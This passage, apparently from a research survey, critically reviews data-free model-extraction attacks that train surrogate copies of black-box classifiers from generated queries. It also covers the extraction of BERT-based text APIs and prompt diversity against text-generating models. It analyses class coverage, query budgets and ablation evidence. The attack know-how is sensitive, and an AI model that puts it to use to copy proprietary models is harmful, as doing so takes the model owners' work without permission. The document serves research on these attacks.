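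Zhou and colleagues did not test DaST without the branches, so its results do not show whether the branches help. The surrogate reached 97.82% accuracy on MNIST with soft labels and 83.95% with hard labels, but only 25.15% and 20.35% on CIFAR-10. Requesting every class equally often was not enough for CIFAR-10, but it's unclear whether the target failed to assign the images to the requested classes or the images were too unlike photographs. The share of queries for which the target returned the requested class would help to answer this. A copier could compute it without extra queries, but the paper doesn't report it.

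DaST aimed to find images that fool the target, and a surrogate with low accuracy on photographs could still help with this. Images altered by one standard method to fool the surrogate with 25.15% accuracy also fooled the target in 59.71% of cases, compared with 59.18% for a surrogate trained on the real CIFAR-10 images.

### *IDEAL* and its random labels

*IDEAL*, introduced in the section on experiments, combines a label loss with an entropy penalty. In each round, it starts a new generator with random weights, trains it for five steps against a frozen surrogate, which uses no queries, and then sends the generated images to the target. Zhang and colleagues keep the number of steps small because a generator trained for longer overfits to the surrogate and produces images that only the surrogate assigns to the requested classes.

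In the formulas, the random label enters the loss but is not an input to the generator, which receives only z. This matters because a generator that cannot distinguish one request from another would have to find an image that suits all of them. If labels are uniformly random and independent of z, the expected loss for an image is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln s_k(x),$$

which is smallest when the surrogate gives every class the same probability. The label loss would then reward vague images, the opposite of its purpose. It can work as intended if the program keeps the same pairs of random numbers and labels for all five steps, so that the generator can learn which label belongs to which z. The paper's reference to a "corresponding" label for each z suggests this, but the description doesn't state it.

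Zhang and colleagues found that the surrogate's predictions favoured some classes even when labels were drawn uniformly, so they added the entropy penalty. Removing the label loss reduced accuracy far more than removing the penalty. Without the label loss, accuracy fell from 96.32% to 15.21% on MNIST, from 86.91% to 12.48% on SVHN, and to about chance on CIFAR-10. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 57.95% to 9.84%, while removing only the penalty reduced it to 54.31%.

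These results may arise because an entropy penalty alone leads to vague images, or because it pushes the generator only weakly towards absent classes. Counting the labels the target assigns would help to distinguish these explanations. The large loss reported earlier from not restarting the generator suggests a further cause, which is that a generator that continues from the previous round may stay close to its old images. A restart prevents this.

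### Queries that *IDEAL* did not count

*IDEAL*'s reported query budget seriously understates the number of queries its code sends. Rosenthal and colleagues examined the published code while developing CaBaGE and found that it sent altered versions of each image to the target but counted them as a single query. For most datasets, the alteration was a mirror image, which doubled the number of queries. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the code also shifted each image by up to four pixels in each direction, giving 162 possible variants of every image (nine horizontal positions × nine vertical positions × two mirror versions). A stated budget of 250,000 could therefore mean as many as 40.5 million actual queries.

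Rosenthal and colleagues removed the alterations and ran the method again, on targets they had trained themselves to similar accuracies.

| Target | Published accuracy of *IDEAL* | Accuracy without the uncounted queries |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 88.41% | 14.00% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 96.32% | 86.40% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 87.65% | 72.60% |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 65.61% | 25.50% |
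| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 68.82% | 20.40% |

The corrected figures come from single runs and may be somewhat too low, because removing the alterations reduced the variety of the surrogate's training images as well as the number of queries. A copier could keep the variety without extra queries by altering each image and reusing the original's label. Still, the 68.82% is not evidence of what 250,000 queries can achieve. The comparisons within *IDEAL* remain useful if every version used the same code, but the gain from class balance applies to an unknown query budget, probably much larger than 250,000.

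### Two surrogates and an entropy penalty

*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) also searches for disagreement, but measures it between two surrogates. Both train on the same images and labels and differ mainly in their random starting weights. The method computes the standard deviation of the two surrogates' probabilities for each image and class, and trains the generator to maximise the average. An entropy penalty on the mean of the two surrogates' predictions is meant to spread the images over the classes.

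The two terms compensate for each other's weaknesses. Disagreement alone doesn't reward an even spread, since the first surrogate could label every image in a batch "cat" while the second labels them all "dog". The entropy penalty alone can reward images that the surrogates can't classify confidently, but if both surrogates give every class a probability of 10%, their disagreement is zero. Disagreement is greatest when each surrogate is certain of a different class. Like the label loss in *IDEAL*, it therefore favors images that the surrogates classify confidently, but it doesn't require choosing a class.

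The table compares DisGUIDE with the method of Sanyal and colleagues, using the figures from each paper. In each row, both methods had the same number of queries. Both also have an entropy penalty.

| Task | Queries | Sanyal and colleagues | DisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, soft labels | 20 million | 91.24% | 94.02% ± 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, hard labels | 8 million | 84.51% | 87.93% ± 1.74 |
| CIFAR-100, hard labels | 10 million | 43.56% | 62.04% ± 1.03 |

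Merely having an entropy penalty can't explain DisGUIDE's 18-point gain on CIFAR-100. The search for disagreement could explain it, but DisGUIDE also retrains on stored queries and uses no drawings. Rosenthal and colleagues did not test the method without the disagreement loss or without the penalty, so the contribution of each is unknown. The final vote between two surrogates explains little of the gain, because single surrogates averaged 60.55%.

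The result counts against a strong version of the argument about surrogate gradients. CIFAR-100 has the same number of test images in each class, so a surrogate with 62.04% accuracy must output at least 63 classes. With hard labels, it could hardly have learned to recognise them unless the target had assigned those classes to some queries. The generator reached most of the classes with only the surrogates' gradients and no real images, so classes that are missing at first evidently don't always stay missing.

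An experiment that varied the size of the store of old queries also casts doubt on the idea that the generator cycles slowly through the classes. On CIFAR-10 with soft labels, the surrogate reached 93.06% accuracy with a store of 50,000 images and 93.36% with a store of a million. The smaller store holds only about 195 batches of 256 images. If the generator had neglected some classes for much longer than that, the small store would have lost its images of them and accuracy should have dropped. This result applies only to soft labels, and DisGUIDE's entropy penalty may have prevented such cycles.

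Class balance seems to matter more with hard labels. DisGUIDE converts an eighth of its images to grey to improve their class balance. This raised accuracy from 85.54% to 87.93% with hard labels, but by only 0.11 points with soft labels. However, the hard-label confidence intervals overlap, and without class counts it is unclear whether better balance caused the increase.

Rosenthal and colleagues note that DisGUIDE could get stuck if both surrogates made the same mistakes, as in the earlier truck example, but report that this did not happen in their experiments.

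### Eight generators, selected queries and a balanced memory

CaBaGE adds three components to DisGUIDE, which act at different stages.

- Eight generators replace the single one, and each makes an eighth of every batch. They share one entropy penalty, calculated for the whole batch, so if one generator makes too many birds, the others can compensate by making fewer.
- The program generates 1,000 images and sends only 250 to the target. It takes equal numbers from each class, according to the surrogates' predictions, and prefers images on which the surrogates disagree. If a class has too few images, the program fills half of the missing places with the images that cause the most disagreement and the other half at random.
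- The store of old queries has a separate section for each class. Training draws equally from all the sections, and when one is full, new images tend to replace those that the surrogates find easy.

The memory uses the target's labels, while the selection step and the generators use the surrogates' predictions. Therefore, only the memory is guaranteed to be balanced across the classes that the target has returned.

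Rosenthal and colleagues tested the components by adding them one at a time, with hard labels and small query budgets. The baseline is DisGUIDE with 12 rounds of training on stored queries for each new batch, the same number as CaBaGE uses. The table shows a selection of the 17 settings, including some where a component lowered accuracy.

| Target | Baseline | Balanced memory | Memory and eight generators | All three |
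|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected network | 42.28% | 72.80% | 76.61% | 74.45% |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 64.01% | 72.27% | 72.35% | 74.46% |
| SVHN, VGG-16 | 88.37% | 86.67% | 83.63% | 84.14% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 22.04% | 28.78% | 28.25% | 26.34% |
| ImageNet subset, VGG-16 | 38.94% | 27.13% | 39.57% | 35.53% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 25.22% | 25.74% | 34.68% | 33.09% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 13.70% | 12.15% | 18.02% | 15.36% |

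The balanced memory sometimes helped a lot, as with Fashion-MNIST and the MNIST case where every prediction may have been "1". But it lowered the average accuracy in 6 of the 17 settings, by almost 12 points for VGG-16 on the ImageNet subset. It seems to help most when the baseline almost completely fails. Sampling a rare class as often as the others may do more harm than good if its queries are few and unhelpful, though nobody has tested this explanation.

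Using eight generators was the most reliable improvement, raising accuracy in 14 of the 17 settings. Part of the gain may come from training the generators more. CaBaGE updates them three times per round, while the original DisGUIDE updates its generator once, and the paper doesn't state which number applied at each stage of the comparison. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 with hard labels, going from one update to eight added about 3.5 points. But the number of generators also matters by itself, since going from one to four with the number of updates fixed added 6.76 points for a CIFAR-10 AlexNet.

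It is less clear why several generators help, but a likely reason is that they start from different random weights and change in small steps, so they end up producing different images. This would support the explanation that a single generator gets stuck near its starting point. The losses themselves don't require the generators to differ. Against a fixed surrogate, the disagreement loss has the same best image for all of them. The shared penalty rewards an even batch, but eight identical generators that each covered every class would satisfy it just as well. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that each generator specialises in part of the data, but they don't report which classes each one produced.

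Adding the selection step lowered average accuracy in 9 of the 17 settings, although many of the differences are within the margin of error. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that every component improves accuracy, which overstates the benefit of this step. It is probably weak because it depends on the surrogates. When they are only 30% accurate, selecting an equal number of images per predicted class may give very unequal numbers per target class. The full method, CaBaGE, was significantly better than the baseline in 10 of the 13 settings that had nine runs each, and significantly worse in one, VGG-16 on SVHN, where accuracy fell from 88.37% to 84.14%.

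Some of CaBaGE's advantage over the original DisGUIDE comes from more training on stored queries rather than from class balance. For an AlexNet trained on MNIST, DisGUIDE reached 18.11% with three rounds of this training and 74.10% with twelve. The full CaBaGE reached 86.08%, so more training on the same labels accounts for 56 of the 68 points between the two methods. Poor results that seem to come from missing classes can therefore be partly due to too little training of the surrogate.

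### The CIFAR-100 result

CaBaGE's strongest result is on CIFAR-100 with soft labels and 10 million queries. Its surrogate reached 75.96% accuracy, compared with 69.47% for DisGUIDE and 77.52% for the target. It matched DisGUIDE's final accuracy after 2.43 million queries. Agreement with the target was 89.56%, compared with 77.64% for DisGUIDE. That is a gain of 11.92 points, while accuracy rose by 6.49.

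This comparison doesn't isolate class balance either. CaBaGE trains its surrogates on the squared difference between logits, which it recovers from the probabilities, while the DisGUIDE paper describes cross-entropy between probabilities. The experiments on label entropy showed that such a change in the loss can alter accuracy by more than 10 points. In addition, the 69.47% comes from the DisGUIDE paper, not from a new run with CaBaGE's settings.

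The hard-label result, where accuracy rose from 58.72% to 64.45%, is better evidence for CaBaGE's components because both methods use cross-entropy in that setting. On CIFAR-10, the gains were only 0.34 points with soft labels and 1.35 with hard labels. The larger gains with 100 classes are consistent with coverage becoming harder as the number of classes grows, but CIFAR-10 also left much less room for improvement.

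### Remedies that use the target's weights

Shao and colleagues use white-box distillation, where the target's gradients are available. They give their generator random numbers and a class as input, and use the gradients to correct images that the target doesn't assign to that class. They also use contrastive learning, which trains a network to give some pairs of items similar features and other pairs different ones. Here, the target's and the student's features for the same image should be similar, and features for different images in the batch should differ. They aim to make the images more varied both within and between classes.

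Very little of this carries over to black-box extraction. A copier could use a generator with a class input, but would have to use the surrogate's features and gradients instead of the target's. The class input would then have the same weakness as in DaST.

Lyu and colleagues tried to correct the generator's bias toward certain classes, which they had linked to its reliance on particular frequencies. Their method splits features from a middle layer of the generator into amplitudes, which give the strength of each frequency, and phases, which give its position. It multiplies the amplitudes by random factors between 0.75 and 1.8 and adds amplitudes from another class. It leaves the phases unchanged to preserve the structure of the image.

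A second component, meant to keep training stable, removes the strongest tenth of an image's frequencies and trains a decoder to restore the image from a network's features. The features come from the target while the generator trains, and from the student while the student trains. The researchers tested both components with a VGG-11 target trained on CIFAR-100 to 71.32% accuracy.

| Frequency augmentation | Frequency reconstruction | Student's accuracy |
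|---|---|---|
| no (an earlier method of mixing features instead) | no | 71.41% |
| yes | no | 71.83% |
| no (an earlier method of mixing features instead) | yes | 71.95% |
| yes | yes | 72.16% |

The augmentation added 0.42 points, and both components together added 0.75. The paper gives no error bars, and it gives 72.06% in other tables for what seems to be the same full method, so differences of 0.1 point mean little. Since the earlier method also mixes features, the table doesn't show how much either kind of mixing helps compared with no mixing.

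It is also unclear whether the augmentation changes what the generator tends to produce. The text describes it as part of the generator's training, but the published algorithm applies it only when making images for the student. In that case, the generator's tendencies would stay the same and the student would get more varied images, much as with mixup. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that uneven guidance from the target causes the concentration. The augmentation could in principle work in extraction because it doesn't need the target's weights, but the reconstruction step does need them.

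### Starting from a ready-trained image model

*DiMEx* addresses the meaningless images at the start of training by replacing the generator with Stable Diffusion, a public model that already produces realistic pictures. The attack keeps the model's weights fixed and searches the list of numbers from which the model makes each picture. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good inputs with few trials. After finding a promising point, it also queries slightly altered versions of that point.

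With just 2,000 queries, *DiMEx* reports 52.1% agreement on SVHN, over 16% better than earlier methods with untrained generators. This supports the idea that meaningless early images waste queries, at least when the budget is tiny. It is weaker evidence for larger budgets, since noise alone can produce a fairly accurate SVHN surrogate. The method is data-free only in that the copier has no images from the target's task, because it uses Stable Diffusion, which learned from a vast number of real pictures.

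Realistic pictures do not guarantee class coverage, and the search has no term that rewards it. It looks for single images on which the target's answer has high entropy:

$$z^{*}=\arg\max_{z}\;H\big(T(G(z))\big).$$

A hundred images that all look like something between a 3 and an 8 could score well even if the other eight digits never appeared. The objective also favours images that are ambiguous among many classes over those on an ordinary border between two. An image exactly between two classes has an entropy of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while one to which the target assigns equal probability for all ten digits has 2.30. The clouds add more queries in the same places, which may help to locate a border but does little for coverage.

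The objective is also poorly suited to the stated setting, in which the target returns only its top class. These hard labels always have zero entropy, so they could not guide the search, and the good result would have to come from the image model and the clouds. If the search used probabilities instead, the attacker had more information than the stated setting allows.

### What each remedy needs

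The methods differ most in which model determines an image's class. For each method, the table lists this model and the explanation of query concentration that the method's results bear on.

| Remedy | Model that determines the class | Other requirements | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy penalty | Surrogate | Something that discourages vague images | The target's uneven classes create a skew, but training can remove it |
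| Requested classes in *IDEAL* | Surrogate | Few training steps and frequent restarts | An entropy penalty alone gives too little guidance |
| Two surrogates in DisGUIDE | Both surrogates | Training a second surrogate | Surrogate gradients can reach most classes, even with a disagreement loss |
| Eight generators in CaBaGE | Both surrogates | Storage for more generators, but no extra queries | A single generator tends to stay near its starting point |
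| Balanced memory in CaBaGE | Target | At least one query in each class | Training on unbalanced labels harms the surrogate, whatever caused the imbalance |
| Frequency augmentation | Target | The target's weights for the full method | Weak support for a bias towards classes that are easy to generate |
| Ready-trained image model | Target | A large public image model, and probabilities for the search as written | Meaningless images waste early queries |

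The most direct evidence is for the explanation that the target assigns unnatural images unevenly to its classes. Sanyal and colleagues counted the target's labels and showed that a penalty could even them out. The gains from restarts and from using several generators suggest that generators may also get stuck, but those experiments measured only accuracy. The theoretical argument that a disagreement loss favours collapse remains largely untested. DisGUIDE and CaBaGE always combine that loss with an entropy penalty, so their success shows only that the combination works.

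## Unknown, unequal and unlisted classes

Measuring class coverage requires a known list of classes, and class balance treats an even spread over them as the ideal. Both suit CIFAR-10 but work less well when the copier doesn't know how many classes there are, when some classes are much rarer than others, when there are more classes than queries in a batch, or when the target's output isn't limited to a list of classes.

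### When the number of classes is unknown

Soft labels reveal the number of classes, K, but when a target returns only its top class, the copier discovers the classes one at a time. Most extraction papers still assume the copier knows K in advance. Rosenthal and colleagues dropped this assumption in CaBaGE's hard-label experiments. They added an output to the surrogates whenever the target returned a new label. The disagreement term and the entropy penalty cover only the labels found so far, and the space for storing old queries is split among those labels.

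An attacker who doesn't know how many classes the target has can't calculate what fraction of them the queries cover. If the target has 100 classes and has returned 60 of them, a generator that spreads its images evenly over those 60 appears to have perfect coverage and balance. The entropy penalty can't reward the generator for producing a 61st class, because the surrogates have no output for it. The search for disagreement might still lead to one, but only by accident.

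The worst case is a first batch in which the target labels every image "bird". A softmax over a single output always gives a probability of 1, so the surrogates cannot disagree, the entropy is zero, and the formulas give the generator no gradient. Only new random numbers could then produce a second label. Rosenthal and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it is plausible, since two of the four CIFAR-10 networks that Menn and colleagues tested gave all their noise images the same label.

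CaBaGE evidently found many classes anyway. Its 64.45% accuracy on CIFAR-100 requires at least 65 of the 100 classes, and its 15.36% on one Tiny ImageNet target requires at least 31 of 200. Rosenthal and colleagues don't report how many distinct labels the target returned, and they didn't run CaBaGE with K known, so it's unclear how much not knowing K hurt its results.

### Estimating the classes that have not appeared

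Without K, a copier can still estimate the chance that the next query will get a new label. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method during their wartime codebreaking. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, gives the formula for n queries:

$$\widehat{M}=\frac{\text{number of labels seen exactly once}}{n}$$

Suppose 1,000 queries produce 40 different labels, 12 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next query brings a new label is then 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This works because a query's label is missing from the other 999 queries only if it appeared exactly once, so each of those 12 queries would have brought a new label if it had come last.

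The estimated 1.2% is the total probability of all unseen classes, which could be one class or 60 classes with a probability of 0.02% each. Ecologists estimate the minimum number of unseen types separately, by squaring the number of types seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. Here that gives 144/18, or 8 more classes. The copier would then have found at most about 83% of the classes, even though 98.8% of further queries would get a familiar label. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies these methods to software testing, distinguishes the two quantities as "species coverage" and "sample coverage".

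Both estimates also describe the queries, not real images. Nayak and colleagues' 50,000 noise images were all labelled "frog", except for one "cat" and 28 images in two other classes. At most two labels appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next noise image gets a new label is one or two in 50,000. That is probably about right for noise, but the six missing classes make up 60% of the real test images.

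Noise images are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as the formula requires. A generator in training violates this assumption because its probabilities change and its successive images tend to be alike. If it produces 500 birds and then 500 cats, no label appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero even though eight classes are still missing. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that when items in a sequence tend to repeat, the estimate's error may not shrink to zero however long the sequence is.

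Software testers have a similar problem. They use programs called fuzzers, which generate huge numbers of inputs to look for bugs. Many fuzzers build inputs from earlier ones that revealed something new. Böhme ran one such fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the bias of the estimates decreased as inputs accumulated. However, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* found that estimators designed for fixed sampling substantially underestimate the remaining risk, and that a tester who relies on them may need a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

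In extraction, the chance of seeing a new label could be higher or lower than the estimate from past queries. An entropy penalty may raise it by making rare classes more common, while a generator that gets stuck lowers it. Freezing the generator and drawing new random numbers would make the queries independent again, but the estimate would apply only to that version of the generator.

### Whether rare classes deserve equal shares

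If a fraud detector flags one payment in a hundred, a perfectly balanced query set would be one in which it flags half of the queries. An even split is a natural choice if every class matters equally to the copier. If the copier wants accuracy on inputs as they occur in practice, common classes should get more queries than rare ones, but not in full proportion to their frequency, because each extra query in a class improves the copy less.

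A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let π_k be the real share of class k and n_k the number of queries in it, and suppose that the surrogate's error rate on the class is c/n_k for some constant c. Minimising the total error

$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\frac{c}{n_k}$$

for a fixed number of queries makes n_k proportional to the square root of π_k. If two classes make up 90% and 10% of real inputs, they should get 75% and 25% of the queries. Real classes also differ in difficulty, and queries in one class can teach the surrogate about another, so this is only a rough guide. A copier without data doesn't know the real shares anyway, and the target's labels for artificial images don't reveal them.

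The target may also perform poorly on its rare classes. *Distilling Balanced Knowledge from a Biased Teacher* (2025) corrects for this problem in distillation, producing students that outperform their teachers in most cases. Such a correction improves accuracy but would tend to reduce agreement with the teacher, since the student no longer copies its bias. *Fine-tuning Global Model via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Non-IID Federated Learning* (2022) trained models on unbalanced parts of CIFAR-10 and concluded that images generated from these models could be useless for training a student, so it adjusts how often the generator has to produce each class.

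*Distilling Long-tailed Datasets* (2024) addresses a related task, condensing a dataset into a small artificial one. It compares balanced and long-tailed artificial sets of the same total size and favours the balanced one. But researchers in this area usually test on equal numbers of images per class, so the result doesn't show which set is better when classes appear at their real frequencies.

### A mild test of imbalance

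*Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* tested extraction from a target trained on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, with 3,200 to 5,000 images per class. The table compares the surrogates' accuracy with the earlier results.

| Source of the queries | Balanced CIFAR-10 | Unbalanced CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 32.8% | 40.4% |
| Generator of Truong and colleagues | 86.9% | 77.6% |
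| Generator of Sanyal and colleagues | 89.6% | 76.6% |
| The paper's entropy-trained generator | 88.5% | 78.3% |

The paper concludes that its method works whether or not the target's training data were balanced. Its test of this is weak because none of the classes is rare. The largest class has only 1.6 times as many images as the smallest, and if the sizes increase in equal steps, the effective number of classes is 9.9. In a common long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, class sizes range from 5,000 images down to 50, and the effective number is about 5.2.

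The lead of 0.7 points over the Truong generator is also small for an experiment without error bars. The three generators scored about 9 to 13 points lower than on the balanced data, while noise scored higher. The generators' drop seems too large for such a slight imbalance. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of the unbalanced target, so a weaker target could explain part of the drop. Accuracy on the smallest classes would be more informative than the average. Rosenthal and colleagues also note that it is not yet known how well current methods work on targets trained on unbalanced data.

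### A thousand classes in a batch of 250

A batch of 250 queries can include at most 250 of 1,000 classes. Even a generator that produces every class with equal probability would cover only about 221 per batch on average, because some classes would repeat. The label entropy of such a batch would be about 5.36 nats, or 212 effective classes. Measuring over 10,000 pooled queries avoids this problem, since the same generator would usually cover all 1,000 classes.

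It doesn't help a generator that trains on the entropy of single batches. With confident answers, the highest possible entropy is ln 250, or 5.52 nats, and the generator could reach it by producing the same 250 classes every time. To go higher, it has to make vague images. Besides the average entropy of the single answers, label entropy consists only of mutual information, which is at most ln N for a batch of N queries because a label can't reveal more than which of the N queries it came from. If the batch reaches the maximum of ln K, the surrogate's answers s(x_i) must therefore satisfy

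$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}H\big(s(x_i)\big)\;\ge\;\ln K-\ln N=\ln\frac{1000}{250}=\ln 4.$$

The surrogate must, on average, be at least as unsure about each image as if it were choosing evenly among four classes. With ten classes, the right-hand side is negative, so this requirement disappears. An entropy penalty can therefore allow confident answers on CIFAR-10 but conflict with them on the full ImageNet task.

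CaBaGE reduces the conflict by weighting its penalty by 4/(10 + K), where K is the number of classes found so far. The weight falls from 0.2 for ten classes to 0.004 for 1,000, although the accompanying text states that it should increase with the number of classes. A lower weight also does less to encourage an even spread across classes.

Its selection step fails more abruptly. Rosenthal and colleagues reserve 250/K places in the batch for each of the K classes, rounded down, which gives 25 places per class for ten classes, 2 for a hundred and 1 for 200. Above 250 classes, the number of reserved places is zero, and the program fills the whole batch without balancing the classes. Their largest task had 200 classes, so the experiments did not test this case.

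### Combinations of features in tables

Many classifiers for tables have only two classes, such as "will repay" and "will default", so full class coverage is easy to reach and means little. Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026), in *TabKD*, instead measure coverage of the inputs. Their method divides the range of each feature, such as age or income, into eight bins. It learns the borders so that the target gives similar answers within a bin and different answers across bins. It then counts how many pairs of bins from two different features occur together in the queries. With F features, K bins per feature and V the set of combinations reached,

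$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|V|}{\binom{F}{2}K^2}.$$

The Adult income-prediction dataset has 14 features, which form 91 pairs with 64 combinations each, or 5,824 combinations in total. The generator's loss again uses entropy to reward an even spread over each pair's combinations, and it also rewards disagreement between surrogate and target. The bins stay fixed during this stage because otherwise they and the generator could adapt to each other and inflate the coverage.

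Pereira and colleagues compared TabKD with five other methods on four two-class datasets, using four types of target model for each. TabKD had the highest agreement with the target in 14 of the 16 cases, and its agreement ranged from 81.1% to 97.0% across all 16. The comparison may not be fair, because the other methods had 9,600 queries each and the paper doesn't state TabKD's total. TabKD trains for 630 steps with batches of 128, so it would use about 80,000 queries if every step required a new batch.

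High agreement can also hide failure on the rarer class. In the credit-card dataset, about 78% of customers don't default. TabKD's surrogate agreed with one target 87.7% of the time, but its AUC was 49.0%. AUC is the probability that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, so the surrogate did no better than chance. A rival method with 87.5% agreement had an AUC of 77.4%.

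Replacing the learned bins with bins of equal width reduced agreement on Adult from 86.1% to 33.0% for one target and from 81.1% to 42.0% for another. Adult has two classes, so 33% agreement is worse than guessing, and something other than poor coverage probably went wrong in that run. On a mushroom dataset, the change made little difference and helped with one target. Pereira and colleagues also show that agreement increases with coverage. However, they count combinations cumulatively, so coverage can only rise during training, and agreement would normally rise as well. They did not test the method without its coverage term.

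Queries that cover every pair of feature values can miss a class completely. Suppose a target has three features, each either low or high, and returns "yes" only if an odd number of them are high. Four queries, one with all features low and three with exactly two high, cover every combination of values for any two features exactly once, but the target returns "no" to all four. Pereira and colleagues suggest that more complex datasets may need combinations of three or more features.

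### Random words and sentence pairs

In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) queried text classifiers with random words instead of static. One target, based on the language model BERT, takes two sentences and predicts whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). They made the first sentence from random words and tried several ways of making the second.

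| Second sentence | Labels from the target | Surrogate's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New random words | almost always neutral or contradiction | 54.64% |
| Words of the first sentence, shuffled | mostly entailment | 66.56% |
| First sentence with three words replaced | fairly balanced | 78.13% |
| First sentence with four words replaced | fairly balanced | 77.74% |

The target itself was 85.8% accurate. One or two labels dominated when the two sentences in a query shared too few or too many words, and a simple rule about overlap fixed this without training a generator. But the rule also made the queries more like the real data, in which the two sentences often share many words, so better balance may not explain the whole gain. Krishna and colleagues don't publish the label counts.

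The surrogate also had a head start, because it began from the public version of BERT and already knew a lot about language. On a question-answering task, a surrogate that started from BERT reached an F1 score of 79.1 with random-word queries, while a smaller network without such pretraining reached at most 55.9. (F1 measures how well the words of two answers match, up to 100.)

A much stronger skew appeared when the target could reject a question as unanswerable. The target rejected 97.2% of the random-word queries, although only 33.4% of the questions in its training data were unanswerable. The surrogate's F1 was 70.9 on unanswerable questions but 26.6 on answerable ones. An image classifier with a "none of these" class might similarly assign most of an untrained generator's output to that class. Krishna and colleagues point out that a copier would notice the skew and could discard most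 of the "unanswerable" responses.

### When the target writes free text

A model that writes free text has no list of classes, so researchers usually measure how varied the prompts are. They can sort the prompts into topics with a clustering algorithm or a second language model, then count the topics or compute the entropy of their distribution. They can also use measures such as the Vendi Score to compare the prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

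Measured coverage depends on how finely someone divides the topics. A thousand prompts might cover 20 of 20 broad topics but only 60 of 200 narrow ones. If the topics come from clustering the prompts themselves, coverage is always 100%, because every cluster contains at least one prompt. A list of topics from another source avoids this problem, but it can't reveal topics missing from both the list and the prompts.

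Topics also differ from tasks. Summarising an article about whales and translating it are two tasks on one topic. Counting combinations of topic and task, as TabKD does for features, would distinguish these prompts, but 50 topics and 20 tasks already make 1,000 combinations. A single prompt can also ask for both a summary and a translation. The task shares then add up to more than 1, so the usual formula for label entropy no longer applies. Böhme has a separate statistical model for inputs that can belong to several types.

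Measures of prompt diversity also don't account for the target's answers. A thousand varied prompts might all get the same refusal, much as varied images of static all get the label "frog". For embedding measures, the comparison by Su and colleagues also did not test whether more diverse prompts produce a better copy.

Question answering provides some evidence on this, because the answers are pieces of text. Krishna and colleagues trained five targets that differed only in their random seed and compared their answers. The average F1 between two targets was 90.4 on real test questions but 41.2 on random-word queries, so many answers to random words depended on the particular target. Surrogates trained on the queries where the five targets agreed most were consistently better than surrogates trained on the same number of queries where they agreed least.
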